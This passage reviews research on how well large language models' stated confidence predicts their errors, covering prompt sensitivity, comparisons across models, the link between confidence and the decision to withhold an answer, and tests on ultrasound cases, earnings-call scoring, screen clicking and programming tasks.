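Robustness of 0.99 means that confidence typically varied by about one percentage point between versions of the instruction. This is much less than the differences between formats, but a model that always stated 95% would score a perfect 1.00. When a model gave a different answer to the same question, its confidence barely changed, although at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. This low sensitivity suggests that many of these models came fairly close to always stating the same confidence.

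The robustness measure also favors models whose answers change with the prompt, because it uses only the prompts that led to the same answer as the default prompt. If none of the other nine versions leads to that answer, only one confidence figure remains. Its standard deviation is zero, so the question counts as perfectly robust unless the researchers leave it out.

High robustness therefore doesn't guarantee that answers will keep the same ranking when the wording changes. If a model states 95% for most right answers and 94% for most wrong ones, a change of one point is enough to reorder them. This helps explain why the scores here are near-perfect while Ghosh and colleagues found very low correlations. The models they tested also gave figures in a narrow band, and rank correlation depends on the small differences within it. In addition, Ghosh and colleagues changed the form of the confidence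 request, while Xia and colleagues changed only the instruction to answer.

#### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

In Kim and Kang's tests of small open-weight models, stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score after a bare question, with an AUROC 0.134 higher. After the full request for a guess and its probability, the token score was ahead by 0.055. Most of this reversal came with the instruction to give just a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply increased the lead of stated confidence slightly, to 0.153, but adding the short-guess instruction put the token score ahead by 0.019.

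The prompt's instruction matters more than its layout, even when the instruction doesn't mention confidence. Two researchers could ask the same model the same questions, grade the same answers, and disagree about which signal better predicts errors because one of them had asked for a short guess.

Tao and colleagues found that stated confidence beat token probabilities on 11 of 13 closed models. According to Kim and Kang, Tao's team measured the token probabilities under a prompt that also asked for confidence, which is the kind that favored token probabilities on the small models. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain why stated confidence did better, but averaging the token probabilities over the whole reply might.

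### Tone and sample scores

Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the questions to see whether tone affects the confidence a model states, since people rarely write to a model in the neutral style of a test template. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Even without these cues, that correlation averaged only 0.135 for individual questions. Telling the models to base their confidence on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

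The rise in confidence is a change in level, so a customer could correct for it if the tone of the messages stayed the same. But some users are polite and others are annoyed, so the same model could state higher confidence for one user than for another without being more accurate. A single correction would then be wrong for many users.

The weaker correlation shows that the ranking of answers by stated confidence changed relative to their ranking by internal probability. It is less clear whether this made stated confidence a worse predictor of errors, because the internal probabilities are an imperfect guide to errors too. Stated confidence could correlate less with them and still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. Researchers would have to compare AUROC with and without the cues to find out.

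Sample replies in the prompt can affect the ranking more directly. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best confidence scores to use in these samples. When all the samples had the same score, the models tended to give a narrow range of scores, as under template 3 in the invented table above. Very high sample scores made the models' own scores higher and less varied. Sample scores that were close together but not identical worked better. A model's scores could similarly cluster around the numbers that the *Confidence Bench* template uses to define its scale.

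Researchers can easily test whether tone affects the link between confidence and errors, even on a closed model. They could ask the model the same graded questions with and without a complaint at the start, ask for its confidence only after each answer, and compare the gap and the AUROC across the two conditions.

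## Experiments on what the stated confidence responds to

Stated confidence could predict errors for at least three reasons. A model might have information about its own strengths and gaps. It might only recognize which questions are hard. Or its stated confidence might reflect how committed it is to an answer, whether or not that commitment is justified.

Suppose Claude's training data covered a minor Portuguese river well and GPT's did not. If stated confidence reflects self-knowledge, Claude's confidence should be higher than GPT's on questions about the river, and it should predict Claude's errors better than GPT's confidence does. If it reflects difficulty, both models' confidence should be low because the river is obscure, and GPT's confidence should predict Claude's errors about as well as Claude's own does. If it reflects commitment to an answer, Claude's confidence should predict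 whether Claude keeps or withdraws the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

All three could be partly true, and the balance matters because customers use confidence in different ways. A customer who sends each question to whichever model states the highest confidence needs that confidence to reflect the model's self-knowledge. For deciding which of a single model's answers to check, confidence that only tracks the difficulty of the question can be enough.

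### How far difficulty alone can go

In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, the estimator that used only each question's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83. Its ECE was almost zero because its confidence closely matched the share of correct answers at every level. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigned 70% confidence were correct.

A short calculation gives the same AUROC. Let p be a question's chance of a right answer, which was spread evenly between 0 and 1. Right answers come disproportionately from easy questions, so the density of p among them is 2p. Among wrong answers it is 2(1 − p), and the share of wrong answers from questions with a chance below p is 2p − p². The probability that a random right answer comes from an easier question than a random wrong one is then

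AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

None of the 18 closed models in Cacioli's MMLU study scored above 0.806. The comparison is loose because MMLU has a different spread of difficulty, but a model could reach similar scores without evaluating its answers.

The simulation does not show whether the chance attached to each question is the same for every model or specific to one. Only a comparison between models can distinguish the two.

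*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) was an early test of whether another model's token probabilities predict GPT-4's errors better than GPT-4's stated confidence does. It used another model, often a weaker one, because GPT-4's interface did not provide token probabilities at the time. The other model's probabilities predicted errors better on 9 of 12 question sets. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the result strongly suggests that different models tend to fail on the same questions.

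### Comparing models' forecasts with their results

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tests self-knowledge directly in a much larger comparison. Moran and Whiting collected yes/no forecasts from 20 models on six benchmarks between February and April 2026. Most are closed models: Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and Mistral Medium 3.1. The others are open-weight, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Qwen.

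On most of the benchmarks, the researchers withheld some helpful material, such as the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer or the solution to a mathematics problem. Before answering, each model had to predict whether it could succeed without this help. The template required a brief explanation followed by true or false. In a second version, a model that had succeeded with the help had to judge whether it could have done so without it.

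#### A shared scale of difficulty

Yes/no forecasts are hard to compare because some models answer yes far more readily than others. Suppose model A answers yes to the easiest 80 of 100 questions and model B only to the easiest 30. They rank the questions identically, yet their forecasts differ on 50 of them, and the ordinary correlation between the forecasts is only 0.33. All 50 disagreements run in the same direction, with A answering yes and B answering no.

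Tetrachoric correlation uses this pattern. It assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous level of confidence on every question and answers yes when that level is above the model's own cutoff. It then estimates the correlation between two models' hidden levels. In the example, the estimate would be close to 1.

Moran and Whiting used these correlations to look for a single scale that all the models share. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, one scale accounted for 55% of the variation in the forecasts. It accounted for 48% on MMLU-Pro and 36% on LegalBench, which asks about clauses in contracts. They conclude that on factual tasks the models largely agree about which questions are hard and differ mainly in where they set the cutoff. This conclusion is less convincing for LegalBench, where a second scale accounted for another 31%. On the mathematics and programming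 benchmarks, the forecasts did not meet the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

#### Whether the more confident model does better

Models that share a scale may still have some self-knowledge. To test for this, Moran and Whiting compared the difference in forecasts with the difference in results for every pair of models on every question. For example, if model A's forecast was yes and model B's was no, they checked whether A did better. They summarize the comparison with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and call it pairwise calibration. A value of 1 would mean that the difference in confidence always matched the difference in results, and 0 would mean that it did not help predict it.

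The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) and 0.072 on MathBench (competition mathematics). These values are slightly but reliably above chance, but they are close to useless for a customer who wants to send each question to the most confident model.

These tau values may understate how useful confidence is on questions where two models differ in both forecast and result. Suppose two models that are equally good and equally confident on average differ in forecast on 20% of questions and in result on 30%, and that these overlap only by chance, on 6%. Even if the more confident model on each question did better on all of that 6%, tau would be only about 0.23. A tau of 0.037 would mean that it did better on about 58% of them, which is a weak signal but slightly stronger than 0.037 suggests.

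Moran and Whiting also recalculated tau after shuffling the questions separately for each model. This kept each model's forecasts paired with its own results but removed whatever the models had in common. On every benchmark except MathBench, the recalculated tau was well above the actual value. Most of the models' ability to predict their own results therefore cancels out when one model is compared with another, as would happen if they all relied on the same signs of difficulty.

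Even the small remainder may come from differences in overall ability. Suppose model A is stronger than model B, and both predict their success purely from a question's difficulty, with cutoffs that suit their accuracy. Both correctly predict that they will succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. On questions in between, A correctly predicts success and B correctly predicts failure. Tau would be 1, although neither model has any information about its special strengths. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench.

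There is also little sign that the models set their cutoffs for answering yes to suit their overall accuracy, since those that answered yes most often were not reliably the most accurate. Models that answered yes more readily on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

#### Questions that divide the models

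Shared confidence also predicts success less well on questions where the models' results differ. Moran and Whiting scored every question on how widely the models expected to succeed and on how widely they did. The table shows the correlation between the two scores, first for all questions and then only for contested ones, where between 10% and 90% of the models expected to succeed and between 10% and 90% did.

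| | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions without the options) | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MathBench (competition mathematics) | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench (contract clauses) | 0.038 | −0.028 |

The agreement between confidence and results therefore comes mostly from questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. Removing these questions would lower almost any correlation, which explains part of the fall. If removing them halved the spread of one of the two scores, a correlation of 0.591 would drop to about 0.34. The correlation falls further than that on SQuAD and disappears on MathBench. However, when models judged afterward whether they could have solved a MathBench problem without help,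 the correlation hardly changed, from 0.360 to 0.344.

#### The exception in mathematics

MathBench is also the only benchmark where the more confident of two equally accurate models tended to do better. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one model without reasoning training, where the median tau was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of the same type.

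When the template asked for a brief explanation of their confidence, reasoning models often worked through the problem in the reply and based their forecast on how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting counted a reply as a solution attempt if it had at least three of five features, such as mathematical notation, numbered steps or a length of more than 120 words. They had no labeled examples to check this rule against, but they describe the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models as "not subtle".

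They don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging one's abilities without using them. They also point out that the effect disappears when both models can attempt the problems. That could simply be because two reasoning models both solve most of these problems, leaving few on which their results differ.

The forecast matters more to a customer than the definition. A forecast based on a trial solution can still be good, and a model that states its confidence after answering always has an attempt to draw on.

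### What shared difficulty is good for

Moran and Whiting's results count against choosing between models by their confidence, but they don't show that confidence fails to predict errors. If all models state lower confidence on the same hard questions and mostly fail on those, each model's confidence will still be lower on its own errors. Their data include an example. For each benchmark, they asked one model (two for SQuAD) for the same forecast 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict that model's errors. They then predicted the same errors from the average forecast of all the models. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

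| | Own forecasts | All models' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQuAD | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o, MathBench | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, OmniMath | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, SciCode (open-weight) | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Gemini Flash, LegalBench | 0.474 | 0.532 |

The average forecast did better than the model's own in six of the seven cases and practically tied in the other. It predicted Claude 3 Haiku's errors much better than Haiku did. This fits the difficulty account, though averaging alone also helps, because the quirks of different models partly cancel. A model could have some knowledge of its own strengths and still predict its errors less well than the average does. A clearer test of that knowledge would be whether adding the model's own forecast to the average predicts its errors better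 than the average alone.

The models' explanations also contained information that their forecasts left out. The researchers trained a simple program on graded answers to predict errors from features of the question and the explanation, such as length and the number of hedging words. On LegalBench, it raised the AUROC for Gemini Flash from 0.474 to 0.788. The program reached 0.662 using only features of the question, so part of the improvement came from learning which kinds of contract question the model fails. The program also beat GPT-4o's forecasts on MathBench (0.703) and MMLU-Pro (0.706), but did worse on SciCode and OmniMath.

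The results are also limited because the study used yes/no forecasts, which hide most differences in confidence. The model made these forecasts before answering, with only the question to go on, so they can hardly reflect anything but difficulty and general knowledge of the subject. A percentage stated afterward can also draw on the answer and any reasoning that led to it. The study's after-the-fact judgments don't fill this gap, because they cover only questions the model got right and concern whether it could have managed without help. The difficulty account could still hold for percentages, but a separate test would have to confirm it.

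### Commitment to the answer

An experiment in which models did state their confidence after answering suggests another influence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) tested one closed model, GPT-4o, and three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, all without reasoning.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question. In a second call, it received the question and its own answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be right, either with one of ten phrases or with a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, it received the same question and answer, and chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The third prompt didn't include the stated confidence, and the earlier prompts didn't mention that the model could withhold an answer.

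Kumaran argues that if confidence is only an estimate of correctness, it should predict the decision only to the extent that it predicts correctness. The table gives GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The token probability is that of the chosen option.

| GPT-4o, AUROC for | Correctness | Decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
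| SimpleQA, phrases | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.12 |
| SimpleQA, numbers | 0.606 | 0.842 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA, token probability | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-Pro, phrases | 0.615 | 0.759 | 0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro, numbers | 0.552 | 0.753 | 0.20 |
| MMLU-Pro, token probability | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, but it predicted fairly well which answers the model would withhold. The open-weight models showed a similar pattern. Across the four models and two question sets, stated confidence predicted withholding better than correctness by a median of 0.13 when expressed in phrases and about 0.20 when expressed in numbers, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, however, token probabilities also predicted withholding better than correctness, by nearly as much as phrases did.

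The result didn't depend on how cautious the model was. With the standard prompt, which warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers. Without the warning it withheld 35%, but across the four models, stated confidence still predicted the decision to withhold an answer better than correctness.

#### What the difference can show

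A difference of this size is not enough to show that confidence measures commitment, as Kumaran recognizes. If a model decides by comparing its confidence with a cutoff, its confidence will predict the decision perfectly, but it can predict correctness only as well as the available information allows. With a cutoff for withholding answers, the perfectly calibrated estimator in the difficulty simulation would have an AUROC of 1 for the decision and 0.83 for correctness. That difference of 0.17 is close to the average of 0.16 that Kumaran found across all the models, prompts and formats in the study.

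Kumaran then removed the part of each phrase rating that could be predicted from the token probability, which was the better guide to correctness in these models. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the remainder hardly predicted either the decision (0.536) or correctness (0.472), though the remainder of the numerical ratings did predict the decision (0.679). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a commitment signal separate from any estimate of correctness.

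However, a mistaken estimate of correctness would also produce the pattern Kumaran found. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, but the model estimates 40%, states that figure and withholds the answer. The 30-point error helps predict the decision but is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Ruling out this explanation requires assuming that such errors affect the stated figure but not the decision, and the experiment doesn't test that assumption.

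The results therefore show that stated confidence and the decision share a factor that is mostly unrelated to whether the answer is correct. This factor could be a tendency to stand by an answer or a wrong belief about it. In either case, stated confidence predicts GPT-4o's behavior better than it predicts the model's errors.

#### Reasoning models and internal states

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models and added two harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. Only one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, is closed. The confidence and decision prompts now included the model's reasoning. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median difference of 0.16. For Gemini 3 Flash, the AUROC for correctness was between 0.62 and 0.68. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, its confidence was related about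 as closely to correctness as to the decision, so the pattern is less clear for this model than for the open-weight ones.

Because the Gemma models have open weights, Kumaran was able to train simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal state immediately after its answer, before any prompt about withholding it. They predicted the later decision about whether to withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had processed the options or an answer, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

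Almost all the information about correctness therefore appeared only after the model had the options and its answer. This supports the objection to Moran and Whiting's forecasts, since a model that has read only the question may lack much of the evidence that a later percentage could reflect. In this open-weight model, though, the same state contained far more information about the decision.

### Whether confidence drives the decision

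Stated confidence can predict a decision without causing it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence causes models' decisions. It also used GPT-4o as its only closed model, along with open-weight models from Google, DeepSeek and Qwen.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions and got 63.7% right. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. It abstained more often when the token probability of its original answer was lower. This probability, adjusted to match actual accuracy, predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o became more likely to answer than to abstain when the adjusted probability reached about 77%.

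GPT-4o did not choose very well which questions to skip. Skipping more than half of them raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points, to 69.1% on the questions it still answered.

To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B as it chose to answer or abstain. They computed the difference between its states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to its state on new questions or subtracted it. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% and 53.7%, respectively. The intervention therefore changed how often the model answered much more than how accurate its answers were.

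This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but calling that signal confidence is partly a matter of definition. The group measured high and low confidence by how far the probability of the best option exceeded the probability of abstaining. A direction built from that comparison partly represents a preference for answering, so it's not surprising that adding it made the model answer more.

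In a later experiment on Gemma 4, Kumaran avoided this problem by taking the direction from states that preceded any mention of withholding answers. Kumaran also removed the part that token probability and stated confidence had in common. Pushing the model toward low confidence along the part specific to stated confidence still made it withhold more answers. Pushing it toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld few answers to begin with.

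Neither experiment shows that the stated percentage itself causes the decision. In Kumaran's experiment, the model's input did not include its percentage when it made the decision, so the percentage and the decision are more likely to come from the same internal state.

Both of these experiments found a close link between confidence and decisions when comparing answers from the same model. Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test found no correlation between the two, but it compared scores between models, so its result does not necessarily conflict with theirs. The small Qwen2.5 models in Ghosh and colleagues' study are harder to reconcile with this link because they often passed despite high stated confidence. They may be too weak to give consistent answers to different requests.

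The link also means that a customer gains little by asking a model for its confidence and then asking whether to keep the answer. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o kept 34.9% of its right SimpleQA answers and withheld 84.6% of its wrong ones. Scored as a two-valued signal, these choices have an AUROC of 0.60, practically the same as the 0.606 for its stated percentages. The two signals also tend to fail on the same answers, because the model usually keeps a wrong answer that it gave a high percentage.

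## Tests on medical, research and agent tasks

Most of the studies so far used exam questions, trivia or puzzles. Four studies asked models for their confidence on tasks closer to the work customers also give them, such as interpreting medical scans, scoring documents and operating software. In most of these studies, the confidence gave some warning of errors, but how much depended heavily on the task. The models that did best on MMLU did not always do best on these tasks.

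### Ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case has a short patient history, a few images and a list of possible diagnoses. The prompt asked for the letter (A to E) of the most probable diagnosis and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The society's subscribers, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

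Every model answered every case 20 times, at a temperature of 1 so that its answers could vary. The researchers could then compare stated confidence with agreement, the share of the 20 replies that gave the most common answer. They also combined the two into what they call the Top Weighted Score. For each answer option, it is

score = (share of replies choosing the option) × (mean confidence in those replies)

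and the option with the highest score becomes the model's answer. If 14 of 20 replies choose A with an average confidence of 90%, and six choose B with 80%, then A scores 63% and B scores 24%. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| | Accuracy, first reply | Confidence, first reply | Confidence, averaged | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
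| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The combined score helps most for Gemini. A single confidence figure from Gemini was hardly better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.439 to 0.625. The interval for the combined score was 0.731 to 0.920. For GPT-5, the gain was only 0.048, and the two intervals overlapped almost entirely. For Claude, the confidence in the first reply did better than the combined score.

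Most of Gemini's gain comes from repetition, since agreement alone reached an AUROC of 0.790. Adding stated confidence to agreement raised the AUROC by 0.036 for Gemini, 0.027 for GPT-5, 0.008 for Claude and 0.052 for GPT-4o. Some of this increase may come from breaking ties. When a model gives the same answer 20 times on many cases, agreement is 100% on all of them, and only stated confidence can rank them.

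Averaging the confidence figures made them worse for GPT-5 and Claude, which is unexpected because averaging normally removes noise. Han and colleagues suspect that the first replies did well by luck. The first reply's confidence and the average also apply to different answers. The first reply sometimes gives an answer that most of the others contradict, and a model may state low confidence in it. The average leaves out these easily spotted errors because it covers only replies that chose the most common answer.

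#### Calibration of the combined score

Each of the four models' first confidence figures, used without adjustment, gave a worse Brier score than the model would have got by stating its overall accuracy on every case. GPT-5 scored 0.230 instead of 0.221, Gemini scored 0.229 instead of 0.190, and Claude and GPT-4o scored 0.339 and 0.459 instead of about 0.25. GPT-5's ECE was 0.176, more than twice its ECE on *Confidence Bench*.

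The combined score lowered GPT-5's ECE to 0.098 and Claude's from 0.340 to 0.192. Much of this improvement comes from the formula multiplying stated confidence by a fraction that is never above 1, so it can never raise it. This helps when a model is overconfident, but would make calibration worse on a test where the model was underconfident.

Repeating the question also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all 20 replies give the same wrong diagnosis with 95% confidence, the combined score is 95%. The models' answers were fairly consistent from run to run. Taking a majority vote over 20 replies raised Claude's total from 46 correct cases to 52 but lowered Gemini's from 70 to 68.

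The study's main weakness is that the researchers devised the combined score after the fact and tested it on the same 94 cases. The formula has no parameters to fit, which reduces the problem, but they could still have chosen a formula that happened to suit these cases. The quizzes are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Accuracy was no higher on the 72 older cases than on the 22 published since February 2025, but with so few newer cases, only a large difference would be detectable.

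Asking for many replies is also expensive and slow. Gemini used about 8,800 tokens for one reply to a case and 178,000 for 20. GPT-5 took 71 seconds for one reply and a total of 29 minutes for 20. Running the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Han and colleagues found that about ten replies were enough for the results to settle.

### Scoring earnings calls for research

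Researchers in finance and accounting increasingly use language models to turn documents into data. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) examined how much the data depend on the choice of model. The study used 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which analysts question the executives of large American companies. Seven models scored the executives' answers on 13 measures, including sentiment, political risk and integrity.

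Of the seven models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are closed, and the other four are open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All are inexpensive models chosen in November 2025, and some were already old by then. The prompt defined each measure and its scale, then asked for a score, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short justification. It defined confidence as certainty that the score captures what the text expresses.

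The confidence figures hardly varied. About 30% were exactly 0.80, and more than 80% were between 0.70 and 0.95. The correlation between a model's confidence and its distance from the consensus of all seven models averaged −0.08. Higher confidence went with slightly smaller deviations, but a correlation this weak accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Two models also agreed no better when both were confident. The rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.52 over all calls, 0.48 on calls where both stated at least their own median confidence, and 0.33 where both were in their top quarter. The fall doesn't show that confident scores are less reliable, because a correlation can also fall when the scores vary less. On climate and political risk, for example, the models were most confident when they gave a score of zero. The 0.33 also covers only the six measures for which the researchers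 could still calculate a correlation.

#### Why consensus is not truth

Boustanifar and Mansouri measured whether the models agree. They had no correct scores to compare the models' scores with, so these figures don't show how often the models were wrong. A model that differs from the other six could be the only one that scored a call correctly. The same questions also tend to be difficult for different models, so several can make the same mistake.

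One of the 13 measures partly depends on the number of words in each text, which the models had to count and anyone can check. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gave totals about a tenth of the true number, while GPT-4o mini's were more than twice as high as the true number. Closeness to the consensus, meaning the average of the models' totals, therefore doesn't indicate accuracy here. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between models on this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

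The political risk scores show how a habit shared by several models could move the consensus away from a correct answer. In a Best Buy call, executives discussed the effect of import tariffs, which the prompt lists as an example of political risk. GPT-4o mini cited that discussion and scored the call's political risk at 0.75. Qwen's justification also mentioned tariffs, but its score was 0.00, which looks like a mistake. Qwen and Claude 3 Haiku gave a zero to more than 99% of all calls. If five of the seven models had done the same, GPT-4o mini's score would have been the one far from the consensus.

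Confidence may therefore predict errors better than it predicts deviation from the consensus, although the clustering makes a strong relationship unlikely. To find out, researchers would need people to score a few hundred of the calls independently, and they would need to test current models. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer models disagree less with one another, though still substantially.

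### Clicking on the right part of a screen

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software by looking at the screen and choosing where to click or type. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a screenshot and an instruction, and asked for the coordinates of a single click. The click counts as correct if it lands inside the target, such as a button or menu item. The table gives the results on four public sets of screenshots, with the AUROC for confidence stated in one step.

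| | GPT-5.4: accuracy | GPT-5.4: AUROC | Sonnet 4.6: accuracy | Sonnet 4.6: AUROC | Gemini 3.1 Pro: accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 (common apps) | 87.0% | 0.556 | 45.2% | 0.524 | 44.7% | 0.966 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (professional software) | 36.7% | 0.711 | 34.1% | 0.695 | 31.3% | 0.817 |
| OSWorld-G (desktop tasks) | 66.7% | 0.703 | 36.3% | 0.478 | 31.1% | 0.880 |
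| UI-Vision (desktop, more reasoning) | 48.5% | 0.723 | 36.9% | 0.516 | 44.4% | 0.636 |
| Average AUROC | | 0.673 | | 0.553 | | 0.825 |

The average over all 12 results is 0.684. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC of these three models in Cacioli's study of MMLU exam questions, but it is the worst of the three on clicks, where its confidence is close to chance on three of the four sets.

#### The score of 0.966

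Gemini's 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2 is the best result in the study and one of the highest reported anywhere for stated confidence. It comes from 273 clicks. Gemini gave high confidence on 125 of them, averaging about 94%, and 95.2% of those were correct. It gave zero confidence on the other 148, and 2% of those were correct. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the confidence is informative.

There are reasons to doubt this. Gemini missed more than half of these targets, while an open-weight, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hit 88% of them. That suggests many of Gemini's misses had little to do with finding the button. Kumar and colleagues report that about 10% of Gemini's clicks mixed two coordinate systems. A confidence figure that detects badly formatted clicks would be less useful once a developer fixed the format.

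About half of Gemini's replies contained no confidence figure, and Kumar and colleagues say they recorded these as missing. Yet 273 of the 300 screenshots have a score, and 54% of those scores correspond to zero confidence. Gemini may have omitted the figure less often on this set than on the others. But if the software turned some missing figures into zeros, and the same replies tended to have faulty coordinates, the 0.966 would mostly measure broken output. The released records should be enough to check this.

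The models also had only one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 reaches 85.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can crop and enlarge the screenshot, compared with 36.7% here. An agent that zooms in before clicking would make different errors, and its confidence might predict them better or worse.

#### Repeated clicks

Kumar and colleagues also sampled five more clicks for each instruction and measured how many landed within 50 pixels of the original. This agreement had an average AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-5.4, 0.63 for Sonnet and 0.69 for Gemini. It predicted errors better than stated confidence did for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, but worse for Gemini. On the ultrasound cases, however, agreement predicted Gemini 3 Pro's errors far better than a single confidence figure did.

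Combining signals helped less than it did on the ultrasound cases. The researchers tried three simple averages, two of which combined stated confidence with agreement among repeated clicks. The averages beat the best single signal for the same model and test set in only 10 of the 36 combinations of average, model and test set. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which single signal will be best. An average could still be a reasonable choice for a customer who has no graded clicks for testing the options.

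### Forecasting success on programming tasks

An agent can save money if it predicts early that it will fail. In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and open-weight Llama families to estimate their probability of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

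Every model was overconfident, but most predicted which tasks they would solve somewhat better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and had higher AUROCs. The GPT and Llama families showed no such improvement, though several of their models still had higher AUROCs than most Claude models. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before making its forecast. The results may therefore not apply to how most customers use these models.

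#### Paying for mistakes

The second experiment added financial stakes to the forecasts. Each model was offered nine programming contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each one. It saw the result of each accepted contract before the next offer. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and they ran 512 such sequences.

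If a model accepts a share t of the contracts it can fulfill and a share f of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

profit = (t − f) / 2

This equals the AUROC of its accept-or-decline choices minus 0.5. Accepting every contract, or a random half of them, earns nothing on average. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, mostly because they became more selective. From the start, they had been more confident on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, and being selective let them use that difference. Their forecasts barely improved at separating the two kinds of task. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero.

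After failing on half of the tasks, every model was still overconfident, forecasting a success rate above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so the losses came from overestimating those probabilities. This fits the close link between confidence and decisions in Kumaran's experiments. It also means an operator could improve an overconfident agent's choices by setting a stricter threshold outside the model.

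#### Confidence during a long task

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 multi-step software tasks. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file. It gave a new probability of success after every call and a final one after submitting its solution.

Confidence separated successes from failures significantly better at the end of a task than after the first step for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The reasoning models were no better than the others at forecasting their own success.

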